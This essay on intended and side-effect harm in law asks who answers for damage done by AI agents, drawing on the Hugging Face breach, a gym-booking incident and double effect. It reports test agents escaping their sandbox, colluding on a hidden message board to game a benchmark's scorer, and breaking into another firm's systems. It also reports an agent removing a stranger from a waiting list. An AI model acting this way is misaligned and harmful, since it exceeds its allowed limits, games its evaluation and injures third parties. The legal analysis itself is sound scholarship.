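# Intended and incidental harm in law, and who should answer for the side effects of AI agents

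## The problem and three cases

Law and moral philosophy both treat intended harm differently from harm that is a side effect of pursuing another goal. American law punishes a poacher who shoots an eagle but allows permits for wind farms whose turbines kill eagles. AI agents raise the same distinction in a setting that nobody had in mind when these rules developed. An AI agent is an AI system that acts in the world to reach a goal someone gave it, such as repairing software, reconciling accounts or making bookings, and works out most of the steps without further instruction. Suppose that someone gives an agent a lawful task and the agent damages a stranger's property while carrying it out. Nobody at the company that built the agent wanted this. Who answers for the damage, and on what grounds?

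The legal basis for liability is often harder to settle than who should pay. When an employee deletes a stranger's files, a court can ask what the employee knew and whether the employer took enough care. When an AI agent deletes them, that inquiry has a gap, because the person who set the task did not choose the harmful step, and the system that chose it has no money to pay damages and cannot go to prison, whether or not it can intend anything.

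It also matters how the harm relates to the task. Side-effect harm results from pursuing a goal but is neither the goal nor a means to it. For example, an agent fills a shared server with temporary files, and another firm's website goes down. Harm as a means is harm, or a harmful act, that the actor chooses because it helps to reach the goal, as when an agent breaks into the other firm's server to get a file it needs. People call both side effects when the company wanted neither. This causes trouble because several legal and moral tests depend on which of the two occurred.

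### Who might answer

The developer builds the model, the deployer puts it to work in a product or business, and the user gives it the task. Unlike a customer, the injured stranger has no contract with any of them. A customer who dislikes a provider's terms can negotiate or go elsewhere, but the stranger may not know the agent exists until it causes damage.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* adds the cloud provider that hosts the model to the list of possible defendants, and notes that open models, which other businesses can build on, make it even harder to decide which firm should pay. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best positioned to bear primary responsibility, though the companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share when their own choices contributed to the harm. That seems a reasonable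 starting presumption, but probably no more, because a developer tends to know more than the deployer about the model but less about the particular job.

### Compensation, punishment and permission

Tort law deals with compensation after harm. The stranger sues, and if the claim succeeds, the defendant pays for the loss. The stranger can often win without proving that anyone intended harm. Proof of carelessness is usually enough, and for some activities even that is unnecessary. The dispute over AI agents is also about whether carelessness should be required. As Axios describes it, one side would make companies pay for any harm their agents cause, and the other would make them pay only when they failed to take reasonable precautions.

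In criminal law, the state brings a case to punish the offender and must meet a higher standard of proof than in a civil case. For most serious offences it must also prove mens rea, the state of mind required for guilt. That is hard to do when nobody directed an AI agent to do wrong. For example, *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a note by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that Britain's basic hacking offence requires an intention to secure unauthorised access.

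Regulation can apply earlier, by requiring permission for an activity. One example is the AI AGENT Act, a bill now before the US Senate that covers agents that shop and manage accounts on a consumer's behalf. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill would require large platforms to give these agents access. The agents' providers would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, which could deregister those that failed to comply. Providers would also have to follow the user's instructions and avoid foreseeable harm. The bill does not address who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation, so an injured party might still have to look elsewhere for payment.

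### The ladder of fault

Tort and criminal law both grade conduct by fault, and the injury can be the same at every grade. In each row below, a car hits a pedestrian.

| Rung | Meaning | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The conscious aim of bringing the result about | A driver steers at a pedestrian in order to hit them |
| Knowledge | Awareness that the result is practically certain, without aiming at it | A driver in a hurry ploughs through a crowd that blocks the street, wanting only to reach the other side |
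| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A driver sees children at the kerb and races a friend past them anyway |
| Negligence | Failing to take the care a reasonable person would take, whether or not one noticed the risk | A driver reading a text message misses a red light |
| No fault | Harm despite reasonable care | Recently serviced brakes fail without warning |

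The top three rungs depend on what was in the driver's mind. Negligence does not depend on it in the same way. The driver with the phone may never have noticed any danger, and a court compares the driving with what a reasonable person would have done. Most serious crimes require at least recklessness, while negligence is enough for most tort claims over accidents. Only strict liability, a duty to pay for harm even after taking reasonable care, covers the bottom row.

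Driving examples involve one driver and one trip. But a company that runs millions of agents may be practically certain that some tasks will end in harm, while having no idea which ones and taking a good deal of care over all of them. It is not obvious which row this case belongs in.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's online platform, where developers store and share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that the company did not plan to release. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first public account that it had reduced the models' usual refusals and left its production safeguards off so that the test would show the models'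 full ability. An isolated environment was meant to keep them off the open internet.

It failed to do so. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the order of events:

- **8 July:** agents get onto the public internet.
- **11 to 13 July:** agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intrusion, discloses it without knowing whose agents were responsible.
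- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's own data.
- **19 July:** a monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about what looks like a separate matter.
- **20 July:** OpenAI's staff connect the two and inform Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI tells the public.

Attribution therefore came nine days after the compromise began and a week after it ended. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, although its chief executive, Clement Delangue, then said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

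Two outside groups that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the benchmark, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions during the intrusion. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of them failed.

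The agents obtained limited data and credentials, at least compared with what a thief might have taken with the same access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and reports no evidence of tampering with public models. Hugging Face later said that five customer datasets were accessed, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's statement that the incident did not affect customer data refers to OpenAI's own customers. The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account as a relay and another for storage. They only read from the remaining two, which OpenAI found played no part in the compromise of Hugging Face.

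Nobody told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI at first described them as fixed on finding solutions to the test. But Greenblatt reports from the outside inquiry that the most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it. Finding the answers to particular tasks was among the other reasons. On either account, the agents broke in to get a better score. OpenAI calls the actions unintended and a byproduct of attempts to solve the evaluation. That fairly describes what the company wanted, but it is too loose a description of what the agents did. They entered another company's systems as a step towards their goal, which makes the break-in a case of harm as a means. The repair work that Hugging Face then had to do is closer to a true side effect.

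OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so it is unusually simple here to say who should answer, and nearly all the difficulty is in deciding on what ground. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has proposed one. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI under its unfair business practices law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging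 Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the reply of OpenAI's spokesman that California appears to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

The suit doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of response, because a public authority is using civil law partly to recover money and partly to change how a company tests its models. Xinhua lists the remedies as binding orders, restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty will depend heavily on how a court counts violations, and the orders may well matter more.

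### The gym booking

The second case is much smaller and less certain. An Australian whom ABC News called Andrew asked his AI assistant to book his gym classes. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act through websites, calendars and email. In the retelling by Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, the agent got around the gym's limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The booking software did not check whether users were cancelling their own places, and the agent removed the person at the head of the queue, then reported that Andrew had moved from fourth to third. He asked it to put the person back, but it could not.

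Accounts of the harm differ. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) also reports that the stranger lost a place on the list, but the outlet's piece on liability reports that the agent removed somebody from the class itself, which would be a worse injury. Information Age found considerable public scepticism about the whole episode because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, took the report seriously enough to issue advice the next day, describing an agent that did what the user asked in a way the user had not explicitly approved. However, its statement relies on the ABC's reporting and does not independently confirm it.

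Even if the story has been exaggerated, it is a useful test because it is quite unclear who should answer. Andrew was the user, and since he ran the assistant for himself, he was arguably the deployer too. The model was reportedly one of Anthropic's Claude models, but Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, noted that nobody had specified which. The software supplier had left the flaw in place, and Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the "real risk" lay in fragile infrastructure like this.

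The removal was again a means, because it moved Andrew up the list. His request was also more closely connected to the harm than OpenAI's test was, since gaining a place in a queue usually comes at someone else's expense, although he can hardly have expected the agent to remove a stranger. Nobody would go to court over one place on a waiting list, so harms of this size could become very common without ever reaching a judge.

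### The data-loss example

This case is invented. Neither real incident comes with the numbers that several legal tests depend on: how often the harm happens, what it costs, and what it would cost to prevent.

A company runs a maintenance agent that carries out 10 million tasks a year on its clients' computer systems. Once in every 50,000 tasks, the agent damages a stranger's data, which costs the stranger $2,000. That adds up to 200 harms and $400,000 in losses a year. The damage does not advance the maintenance work, so it is side-effect harm in the strict sense.

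The company could add safeguard A, which costs $150,000 a year and prevents 120 of the harms. Adding safeguard B as well would cost another $300,000 a year and prevent 50 more. Some harms would remain even with both safeguards.

| Safeguards in place | Yearly cost of safeguards | Harms remaining | Yearly loss to strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 200 | $400,000 |
| A | $150,000 | 80 | $160,000 |
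| A and B | $450,000 | 30 | $60,000 |

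## Whose intention counts: the agent's, the user's or the developer's

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because the break-in served their goal, but nobody at OpenAI wanted it. Whether anyone intended the breach depends on what counts as intending a result and whose intention the law should consider. The meaning of intention is the easier place to start, because lawyers have argued about it for centuries.

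### Aims, means and virtual certainty

Someone who aims at a result intends it, even if success is unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that the shot will probably miss still intends to kill. People also intend the means they choose to achieve a result. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, illustrates this with an English case from 1960, in which a man bribed a mayor hoping to expose corruption. The court held that, whatever his reasons, he had intended to corrupt a public official, because the bribe was his means of exposing corruption.

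The harder case is a result that someone foresees but neither wants nor needs, which English lawyers call oblique intention. In an example from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, someone puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. The passengers' deaths don't help the claim, and the bomber might be just as happy if they all survived, but knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes.

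English law allows a jury to find that a person intended a result they foresaw as virtually certain, even if they did not want it. The leading case is *R v Woollin* (1998), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his baby son, who died of a fractured skull. The prosecution did not argue that he wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The Lords held that a jury could find the intention needed for murder only if it was sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that Woollin had appreciated this. The trial judge had spoken of a "substantial risk", which was too low a standard, so the Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Even when the test is met, the jury does not have to find intention. In *Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal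 treated foresight of virtual certainty as strong evidence of intention, but not as the same thing.

The US Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, distinguishes purpose from knowledge. The bomber acts with the purpose of destroying the aircraft, but only with the knowledge that people will die. The Code's definition of murder covers both states of mind, so the bomber would still be guilty. The distinction matters more for accomplices, who under the Code must have the purpose of helping to bring about the crime. A developer who knows that some customer will misuse an agent, but would much rather they didn't, lacks that purpose.

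Ashton asks what happens if the bomb will probably fail. The deaths are then unlikely, but they are practically certain if the plan works, so they would count as intended under a refinement that the Law Commission proposed in 1993. This matters for AI agents because they can make many attempts with little effort. Most of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion failed, but a low success rate would not excuse a human burglar who tried that many doors.

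In the data-loss example, the maintenance agent is very unlikely to do harm on any given task but practically certain to do some over a year, which raises the question of whether the company intends that harm. American tort law usually treats a person who is substantially certain of a consequence as intending it. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, advises courts to limit the rule to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular victim or to someone in a small, localised group. Without that limit, every railway and large building contractor would commit intentional wrongs each year. On that view, the company does not intend the 200 harms, though the answer might change if it knew from its records that the agent corrupted the same neighbour's backup every Friday.

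### A means for the agent, a surprise to the developer

In older disputes about software, a court could look directly at what the programmer knew. Ashton describes *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program made deals at about 250 times the going rate. The exchange cancelled them, arguing that the trader using the program had known they rested on a mistake. Since the program always gave the same output for the same input, the court asked what its programmer had known when writing it, and ruled against the exchange.

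That approach works poorly for an agent that chooses its own steps. No engineer at OpenAI wrote an instruction to look for other people's credentials and try them on Hugging Face. Examining the engineers' intentions would show what the test was for, but it would explain very little about the break-in.

Criminal law's rules for people who act through others don't cover a company that only made an AI agent's act more likely. Somebody who uses a program as a tool to commit a crime is guilty of that crime, and somebody who helps or encourages another person's crime may be guilty as an accessory. But as Ashton points out, there has to be a crime for the accessory to assist, and in law an AI agent cannot commit one.

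The same events in the Hugging Face case look quite different at the two levels:

| Event | For the agents | For OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attack the software set as test tasks | An aim | An aim, since the test measured this ability |
| Agents reach the public internet | A means of getting help with their tasks | Neither an aim nor a means; the isolated environment was there to prevent it |
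| Agents enter Hugging Face's systems | A means of learning how the scorer worked | Neither an aim nor a means |
| Hugging Face has to repair its systems | A side effect | A side effect |
| OpenAI's own package server fails on 4 July | A side effect of heavy use | A harm to itself |

OpenAI could still have intended the breach obliquely if it had known that a breach was virtually certain. Its technical report shows that staff knew about earlier incidents. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server, a store of approved software, as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After the server failed on 4 July, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took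 it offline, added protections and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet the next day.

OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the message board's significance at the time. That might not help the company much, because some American courts add together what different employees knew. But even the combined knowledge seems to fall short of the practical certainty that *Woollin* requires. The staff knew that agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, but this did not make it practically certain to them that the agents would attack another company. Their knowledge may still have been enough to make restarting the tests reckless, because recklessness has a lower threshold.

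The agents' side is more complicated than the table shows, because about 700 of them took part. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, sent hundreds of assignments to others. Greenblatt and the other outside investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with that agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. An agent several steps down a chain of assignments may have had only a rough idea of what its work was for.

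Before the attack, the agents had already worked out how to produce the secret strings that counted as answers. They held back because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got its answer improperly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the break-in was unnecessary even for cheating. It was still intended, because intention depends on what the actor believes. For example, a burglar who opens a safe without knowing it is empty still intends to steal.

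*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, as denying that the agent had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He is right that the agent pursued the end it was given, but nobody had asked for the means it used.

A developer's intention can perhaps be inferred from how it trained the model. *Operational Agency* (2026) compares an AI system's goals to a corporate policy, from which courts already infer what a company intends. If a firm designed a model's reward (the score that training pushes it to increase) to get around copyright protection, that would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. The evidence of intent is much weaker in OpenAI's case. Its review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings out of bounds, and that they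 did so more often as one training run went on. But the company reports finding this pattern when it looked back after the incident. An accidental reward is weak evidence of what a developer wants until somebody notices it and leaves it in place.

### A test that investigators could run on software

If the agent's own intention matters, a court needs some way to establish it. Ashton notes that this is in one way easier than with a human defendant, because experts can inspect an algorithm. They can also run it again under different conditions.

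*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in terms of the agent's alternatives. An agent that takes action *a*, which leads to outcome *o*, intended *o* if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action also been certain to bring about *o*. Informally, the agent intended the outcome if guaranteeing it by other means would remove the agent's reason to take *a*.

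In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He knew the fire would destroy the car but did not intend that, because he would still have started the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

The formal version compares expected values:

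E[*U* | *π*] ≤ E[*U* | *π′*, with *Y* held as it would be under *π*]

Here *U* is whatever the agent is trying to maximise, *π* is the course of action it followed, and *π′* is an alternative open to it. The agent intends the set of outcomes *Y* if the inequality holds for some alternative and no smaller set satisfies it. Without that last condition, one could add any side effect to the set and call it intended. The full definition also restricts the circumstances in which *Y* is held fixed, so that results the agent could not influence do not count as intended. All the values depend on the agent's beliefs about the world.

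We can test this on the gym booking, using invented numbers. Moving Andrew up the waiting list is worth 10 to the agent and sending a cancellation is worth −1, so cancelling the stranger's place is worth 9 in total. Doing nothing is worth 0. The table shows what happens when each outcome would occur whatever the agent does.

| Outcome secured in advance | Value of cancelling | Value of doing nothing | Intended? |
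|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew moves up | 9 | 10 | Yes, as the end |
| The stranger loses the place | 9 | 10 | Yes, as the means |
| The stranger is annoyed | 9 | 0 | No |

This fits the automatically generated summary in the OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), according to which the agent cancelled the reservation to move its user up. But in a message that ABC News quoted, the agent told Andrew that it had tested the missing security check on the person at the head of the queue, which suggests another possibility. Suppose the agent valued finding out whether the cancellation would work. Then, even if the stranger had left the list anyway, doing nothing would have taught the agent nothing, so the removal would fail the test for intention. It would look more like a risk that the agent took while experimenting on a live system.

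An investigator could try to settle this by rebuilding the booking system and running the agent many times under different conditions. In one version, the person at the head of the queue would already have left, and in another, the documentation would state explicitly that the check was missing. Comparing how often the agent sent the cancellation would show what it was trying to achieve. The AI Incident Database's *Gym members* page identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6, which would help, but the result would also depend on the OpenClaw set-up and Andrew's exact instructions. A capable model might also recognise the reconstruction as a test and behave better than it did the first time.

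Andrew's intention is easier to describe. The agent served his goal, but NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* reports that he had not instructed it to use the method it used. The model's developer presumably had no view about the gym.

Ward and colleagues deliberately leave oblique intention out of their definition. Ashton includes it. Under his definition, an agent obliquely intends a side effect if, by its own estimate, the effect is almost certain to follow from its action or from the success of its plan. That is close to the English rule and seems usable. His definition of direct intention is more troublesome. It requires that the agent had a choice, could observe the result, could foresee causing it and aimed at it, but an agent meets the aim requirement merely by passing over an alternative that was less likely to cause the result. Bob could have left his garage alone, so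 under this definition he directly intended to destroy Alice's car. Ashton defends this test of aim because it reflects how courts infer intention from conduct, and concedes that a very cautious self-driving car might never leave the garage. Applied literally, the test would erase most of the distinction between means and side effects.

### What the tests have found in language models

Ward and colleagues first applied their test to a video game in which an agent has to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put it in the agent's path, the agent ignored it and ran on to the end. By the test, the agent had never intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course to collect them. The developers wanted both agents to get the coin, so the first agent is a small, harmless example of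 the kind of gap that existed between OpenAI's intentions and those of its agents.

They then tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, by changing one fact in a prompt and comparing the replies. When a user described a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it gave advice about the aspirin instead. This is evidence that it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, GPT-4 was told to make a user say "banana", and that the user would say it only after saying "monkey". The model first steered the conversation towards monkeys and then moved on, having adopted the intermediate step as a means to its goal.

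The test gave an awkward result when GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read mechanically, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. A likelier explanation is that the word "C-4" alerted the model to what it was translating, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The user's added statement was supposed to secure the outcome, but it also changed something else. A lawyer cross-examining an expert witness would surely look for the same flaw.

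Later work has made it more plausible that language models have intentions, but has not settled the question. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) turned the test into a set of benchmarks and concluded that language models can show consistent intentions, including intentions to bring about results that serve a further goal. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a model's degree of belief from some of its answers and used it to predict others, which worked better for more capable models. This finding is relevant because both oblique intention and the counterfactual test depend on what the agent believes.

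Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, rejects the whole approach as a basis for responsibility. On this account, a language model maps inputs to probable outputs, and any purpose it seems to have derives from people. It makes no commitments it could own, and random variation in its output is not choice. This may well be right about moral responsibility. But a court could accept all of it and still use the counterfactual test to find out whether an agent would have left the stranger alone if the removal had not helped. The test concerns behaviour, and its result could be useful evidence against a person or company.

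### Four ways for the law to respond

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law should mostly stop looking for intention in AI software. They think today's programs lack intentions of the human kind, so rules that depend on intention might let the companies behind them escape liability. When the law cannot tell what someone intended, it can already presume that they intended the foreseeable consequences of their actions, or compare their conduct with that of a reasonable person. Ayres and Balkin would apply both methods to AI and place the resulting duties on the people and firms that design, maintain and use it. In their view, replacing an employee with an agent should not lower anyone's duty of care.

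Ayres and Balkin argue mainly that the law's reason for asking what a defendant actually thought does not apply to AI. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for making threats understood that his statements were threatening, because without that requirement people might be afraid to speak lawfully. A program has no liberty to protect and will not censor itself out of fear. Its developers, however, might become too cautious for fear of liability. This seems manageable in a claim for compensation, since a developer has to take only reasonable care, but it is more worrying in criminal law. Ayres and Balkin would apply a test of reasonableness to AI even where a human defendant's liability requires purpose or knowledge, so a hacking offence could punish mere carelessness. Their worked examples, defamation and copyright, involve civil claims,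 where the proposal is most convincing.

Another objection is that their premise is becoming outdated. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that scholars can no longer describe AI agents as machines that simply respond to their programming, because agents can already deceive people and strategically withhold information.

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that intention in law is a tool for allocating responsibility, so whether AI "really" has intentions is beside the point. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court held a man to the sale of his farm although he insisted he had been joking, because his words and conduct had reasonably suggested otherwise. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, of crimes that require intent. Gervais and Nay propose that courts weigh a set of factors to decide whether to treat an agent's conduct as intentional for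 a particular legal purpose. Courts would then attribute that conduct to a human or corporate principal, much as the law attributes an employee's wrongs to an employer. The agent would not become a legal person.

The behaviour they consider relevant includes pursuing an objective through repeated failures and devising strategies that nobody programmed, and they ran an experiment on each. OpenAI's agents did both. The 898 ExploitGym tasks include 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents kept working on problems that may have been impossible, and their persistence led them to Hugging Face.

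A company might object that it could not predict which acts a court would later call intentional, especially if the answer varied between areas of law. Gervais and Nay can reply that this is already true of corporate intent. They also do not propose to apply an agent's apparent purpose directly in criminal law, where they favour targeted use of recklessness and endangerment offences. They class Ayres and Balkin among those who deny that AI can have intentions, but the two pairs agree more than this suggests, because Ayres and Balkin would also let courts ascribe intentions to programs. In practice, they differ in emphasis. After the Hugging Face breach, Ayres and Balkin would look mainly at whether OpenAI had contained its agents with reasonable care, while Gervais and Nay would give more weight to what the agents were trying to do.

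In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) start earlier, with the design of the agent. They contrast agents that obey the law with "AI henchmen", loyal agents that break the law whenever doing so serves their users' interests. They would impose legal duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and require developers to build agents that refuse to act illegally. They are least sure about everyday commercial uses and make their strongest case for agents that exercise government power, where official immunity often blocks lawsuits.

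Some critics think imposing duties on software is too anthropomorphic. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an agent can follow a duty if it can read a law, reason about it and try to comply, whatever else is true of it. The Hugging Face breach lends some support to their proposal for agents with a strong motivation to respect limits. Agents joined that attack after recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks, so knowing the limits was evidently not enough. But no one yet knows how to build that motivation reliably, and a legal duty on an agent with no money does not compensate a stranger it has already harmed.

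In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) are wary of treating software like a human representative. They use agency law, the rules about people who act on behalf of others, to identify harms to avoid, and look to engineering for the remedies. Software interfaces can limit an agent's actions, training can make it less likely to help bad actors, and better explanations can let users step in before it acts. Desai and Riedl would also train agents to observe the duty of loyalty that human representatives owe.

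A working check in the gym's booking interface would have protected the stranger, whatever the agent intended. Technical safeguards worked less well in the Hugging Face case because the agents found unknown flaws in the software that was supposed to confine them. Loyalty is also an uncertain remedy for side-effect harm. The gym agent was, if anything, too loyal to Andrew, and it owed no loyalty to the stranger who needed protection.

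### How jurors judge side effects

Jurors may have to apply rules that depend on intention, and they do not always use the word as lawyers do. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story about a company chairman. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other version replaces "harm" with "help".

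Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of the others said he had helped it intentionally, although his knowledge and indifference were the same. Knobe found a similar gap when he gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant whose order moves soldiers into or out of the line of fire. In that study, 77% called the harm intentional and 30% called the help intentional.

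Many Labs 2, a large replication project that Richard Klein and colleagues published in 2018, repeated the chairman story with nearly 8,000 people in many countries and found an effect at least as large as the original. Researchers still dispute why it occurs. Knobe thinks moral judgement is part of how people understand intentional action. Others suspect that participants say "intentionally" because they want to blame the chairman and have no better way to do so in their answer. The wording matters, since far fewer people agree that it was the chairman's *intention* to harm the environment.

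By the standard of oblique intention, the 82% were not obviously wrong, because the chairman knew that the harm would follow. At a trial, however, the badness of a result can change what people think the defendant had in mind. Given identical evidence about what the developer knew, jurors might find intention more readily when an agent has wiped a hospital's records than when it has wiped a games company's. Professional training may not prevent this, since Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde found in 2017 that the severity of a side effect also influenced French judges. English practice leaves particular room for the problem, because appeal judges have told trial judges to avoid defining intention and to rely on the jury's good sense. The Model Penal Code's narrower test, whether the defendant was aware that the result was practically certain, probably offers more protection.

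Jurors may also be willing to find a guilty mind in a machine. In a 2021 experiment with about 500 participants, Kneer and Michael Stuart described a person, a company or a robot that knowingly ran a risk of serious harm. Participants blamed the three to a similar degree and attributed similar mental states to them. A developer might hope to benefit by inviting the jury to blame the agent.

### California's AB 316

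California no longer allows one version of that argument. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not defend themselves by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section's definition of AI covers all three agents discussed here.

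The section does not make anyone liable. The plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim, and defendants keep their other defences. They may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer may not plead that the agent acted on its own, but may apparently plead that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what it did. These two arguments could be hard to tell apart, because in many cases much the same evidence will support both.

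If the gym booking had happened in California, the section could have applied to Andrew as the user, to the model's developer, and perhaps to Steinberger, if building OpenClaw around the model counts as modifying it. None of them could have defended themselves against the stranger's claim by arguing that the agent acted independently. Each could still have blamed the others, or the supplier that left the booking system unprotected. The section leaves open whether a court may treat the agent's purpose as the company's own. A plaintiff whose claim requires intention would still have to establish the company's intention, either by attributing the agent's purpose to it, along the lines Gervais and Nay suggest, or by proving what somebody at the company actually knew.

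## Double effect: when a foreseen harm may be permitted

Knowing what an agent or a company intended is of limited use unless there is a reason to treat intended harm as worse than other harm. The principle of double effect is the best-known attempt to give one. Under this principle, a person may sometimes cause serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. Philosophers developed the principle for matters of life and death, but much of its structure also applies to less serious harms, such as damaged data or a lost place in a queue.

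### From self-defence to four conditions

Thomas Aquinas is usually credited with introducing the principle, in a thirteenth-century discussion of self-defence. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill an attacker, because doing so shows an excessive love of self. Aquinas answered that one act can have two effects, only one of which the person intends. Someone who strikes an attacker may intend to stay alive without intending the attacker's death. He added that a defender who uses more force than necessary acts wrongly, however good the aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* suggests that the passage can be read as a warning against making the attacker's death the goal, since a person trying to kill will fight more viciously than one trying to survive.

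Catholic theologians later turned this into a list of conditions. A textbook by the French Jesuit Jean-Pierre Gury, first published in 1850, contained all four, and Joseph Mangan gave them their standard modern wording in 1949. In plainer language, they are:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least not wrong.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the harm.
3. The harm is not the means of producing the good effect.
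4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the harm.

An act has to meet all four conditions. The traditional Catholic version also bans killing an innocent person as a means, whatever the benefit. Secular versions tend to be weaker. Under these, a benefit large enough to justify a harm as a side effect may be too small to justify the same harm as a means.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer added the requirement that soldiers try to reduce the harm they foresee to civilians, and accept some extra risk or give up some advantage to do so. One of his examples is the Free French airmen who bombed targets in occupied France during the Second World War. They flew low to improve their accuracy, which protected the people below but put the crews in greater danger. This requirement matters a great deal for companies, because they can meet the four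 conditions without spending anything.

The principle is narrower than people often suppose. Calling a harm a side effect does not justify it. A doctor could not defend giving a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones by saying that the aim was only to relieve pain. Harm done as a means is also not always wrong. Surgeons amputate limbs to save lives, and a dentist may have to probe a sore tooth to find where it hurts.

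### The bombers and the doctors

In the most familiar example, two bomber pilots each kill the same number of civilians. The terror bomber intends to kill them in order to break the enemy's morale. The tactical bomber intends to destroy a munitions factory and knows that people living nearby will die. Most people who consider the two cases think the terror bomber acts wrongly, but the tactical bomber may be acting permissibly if the factory is important enough.

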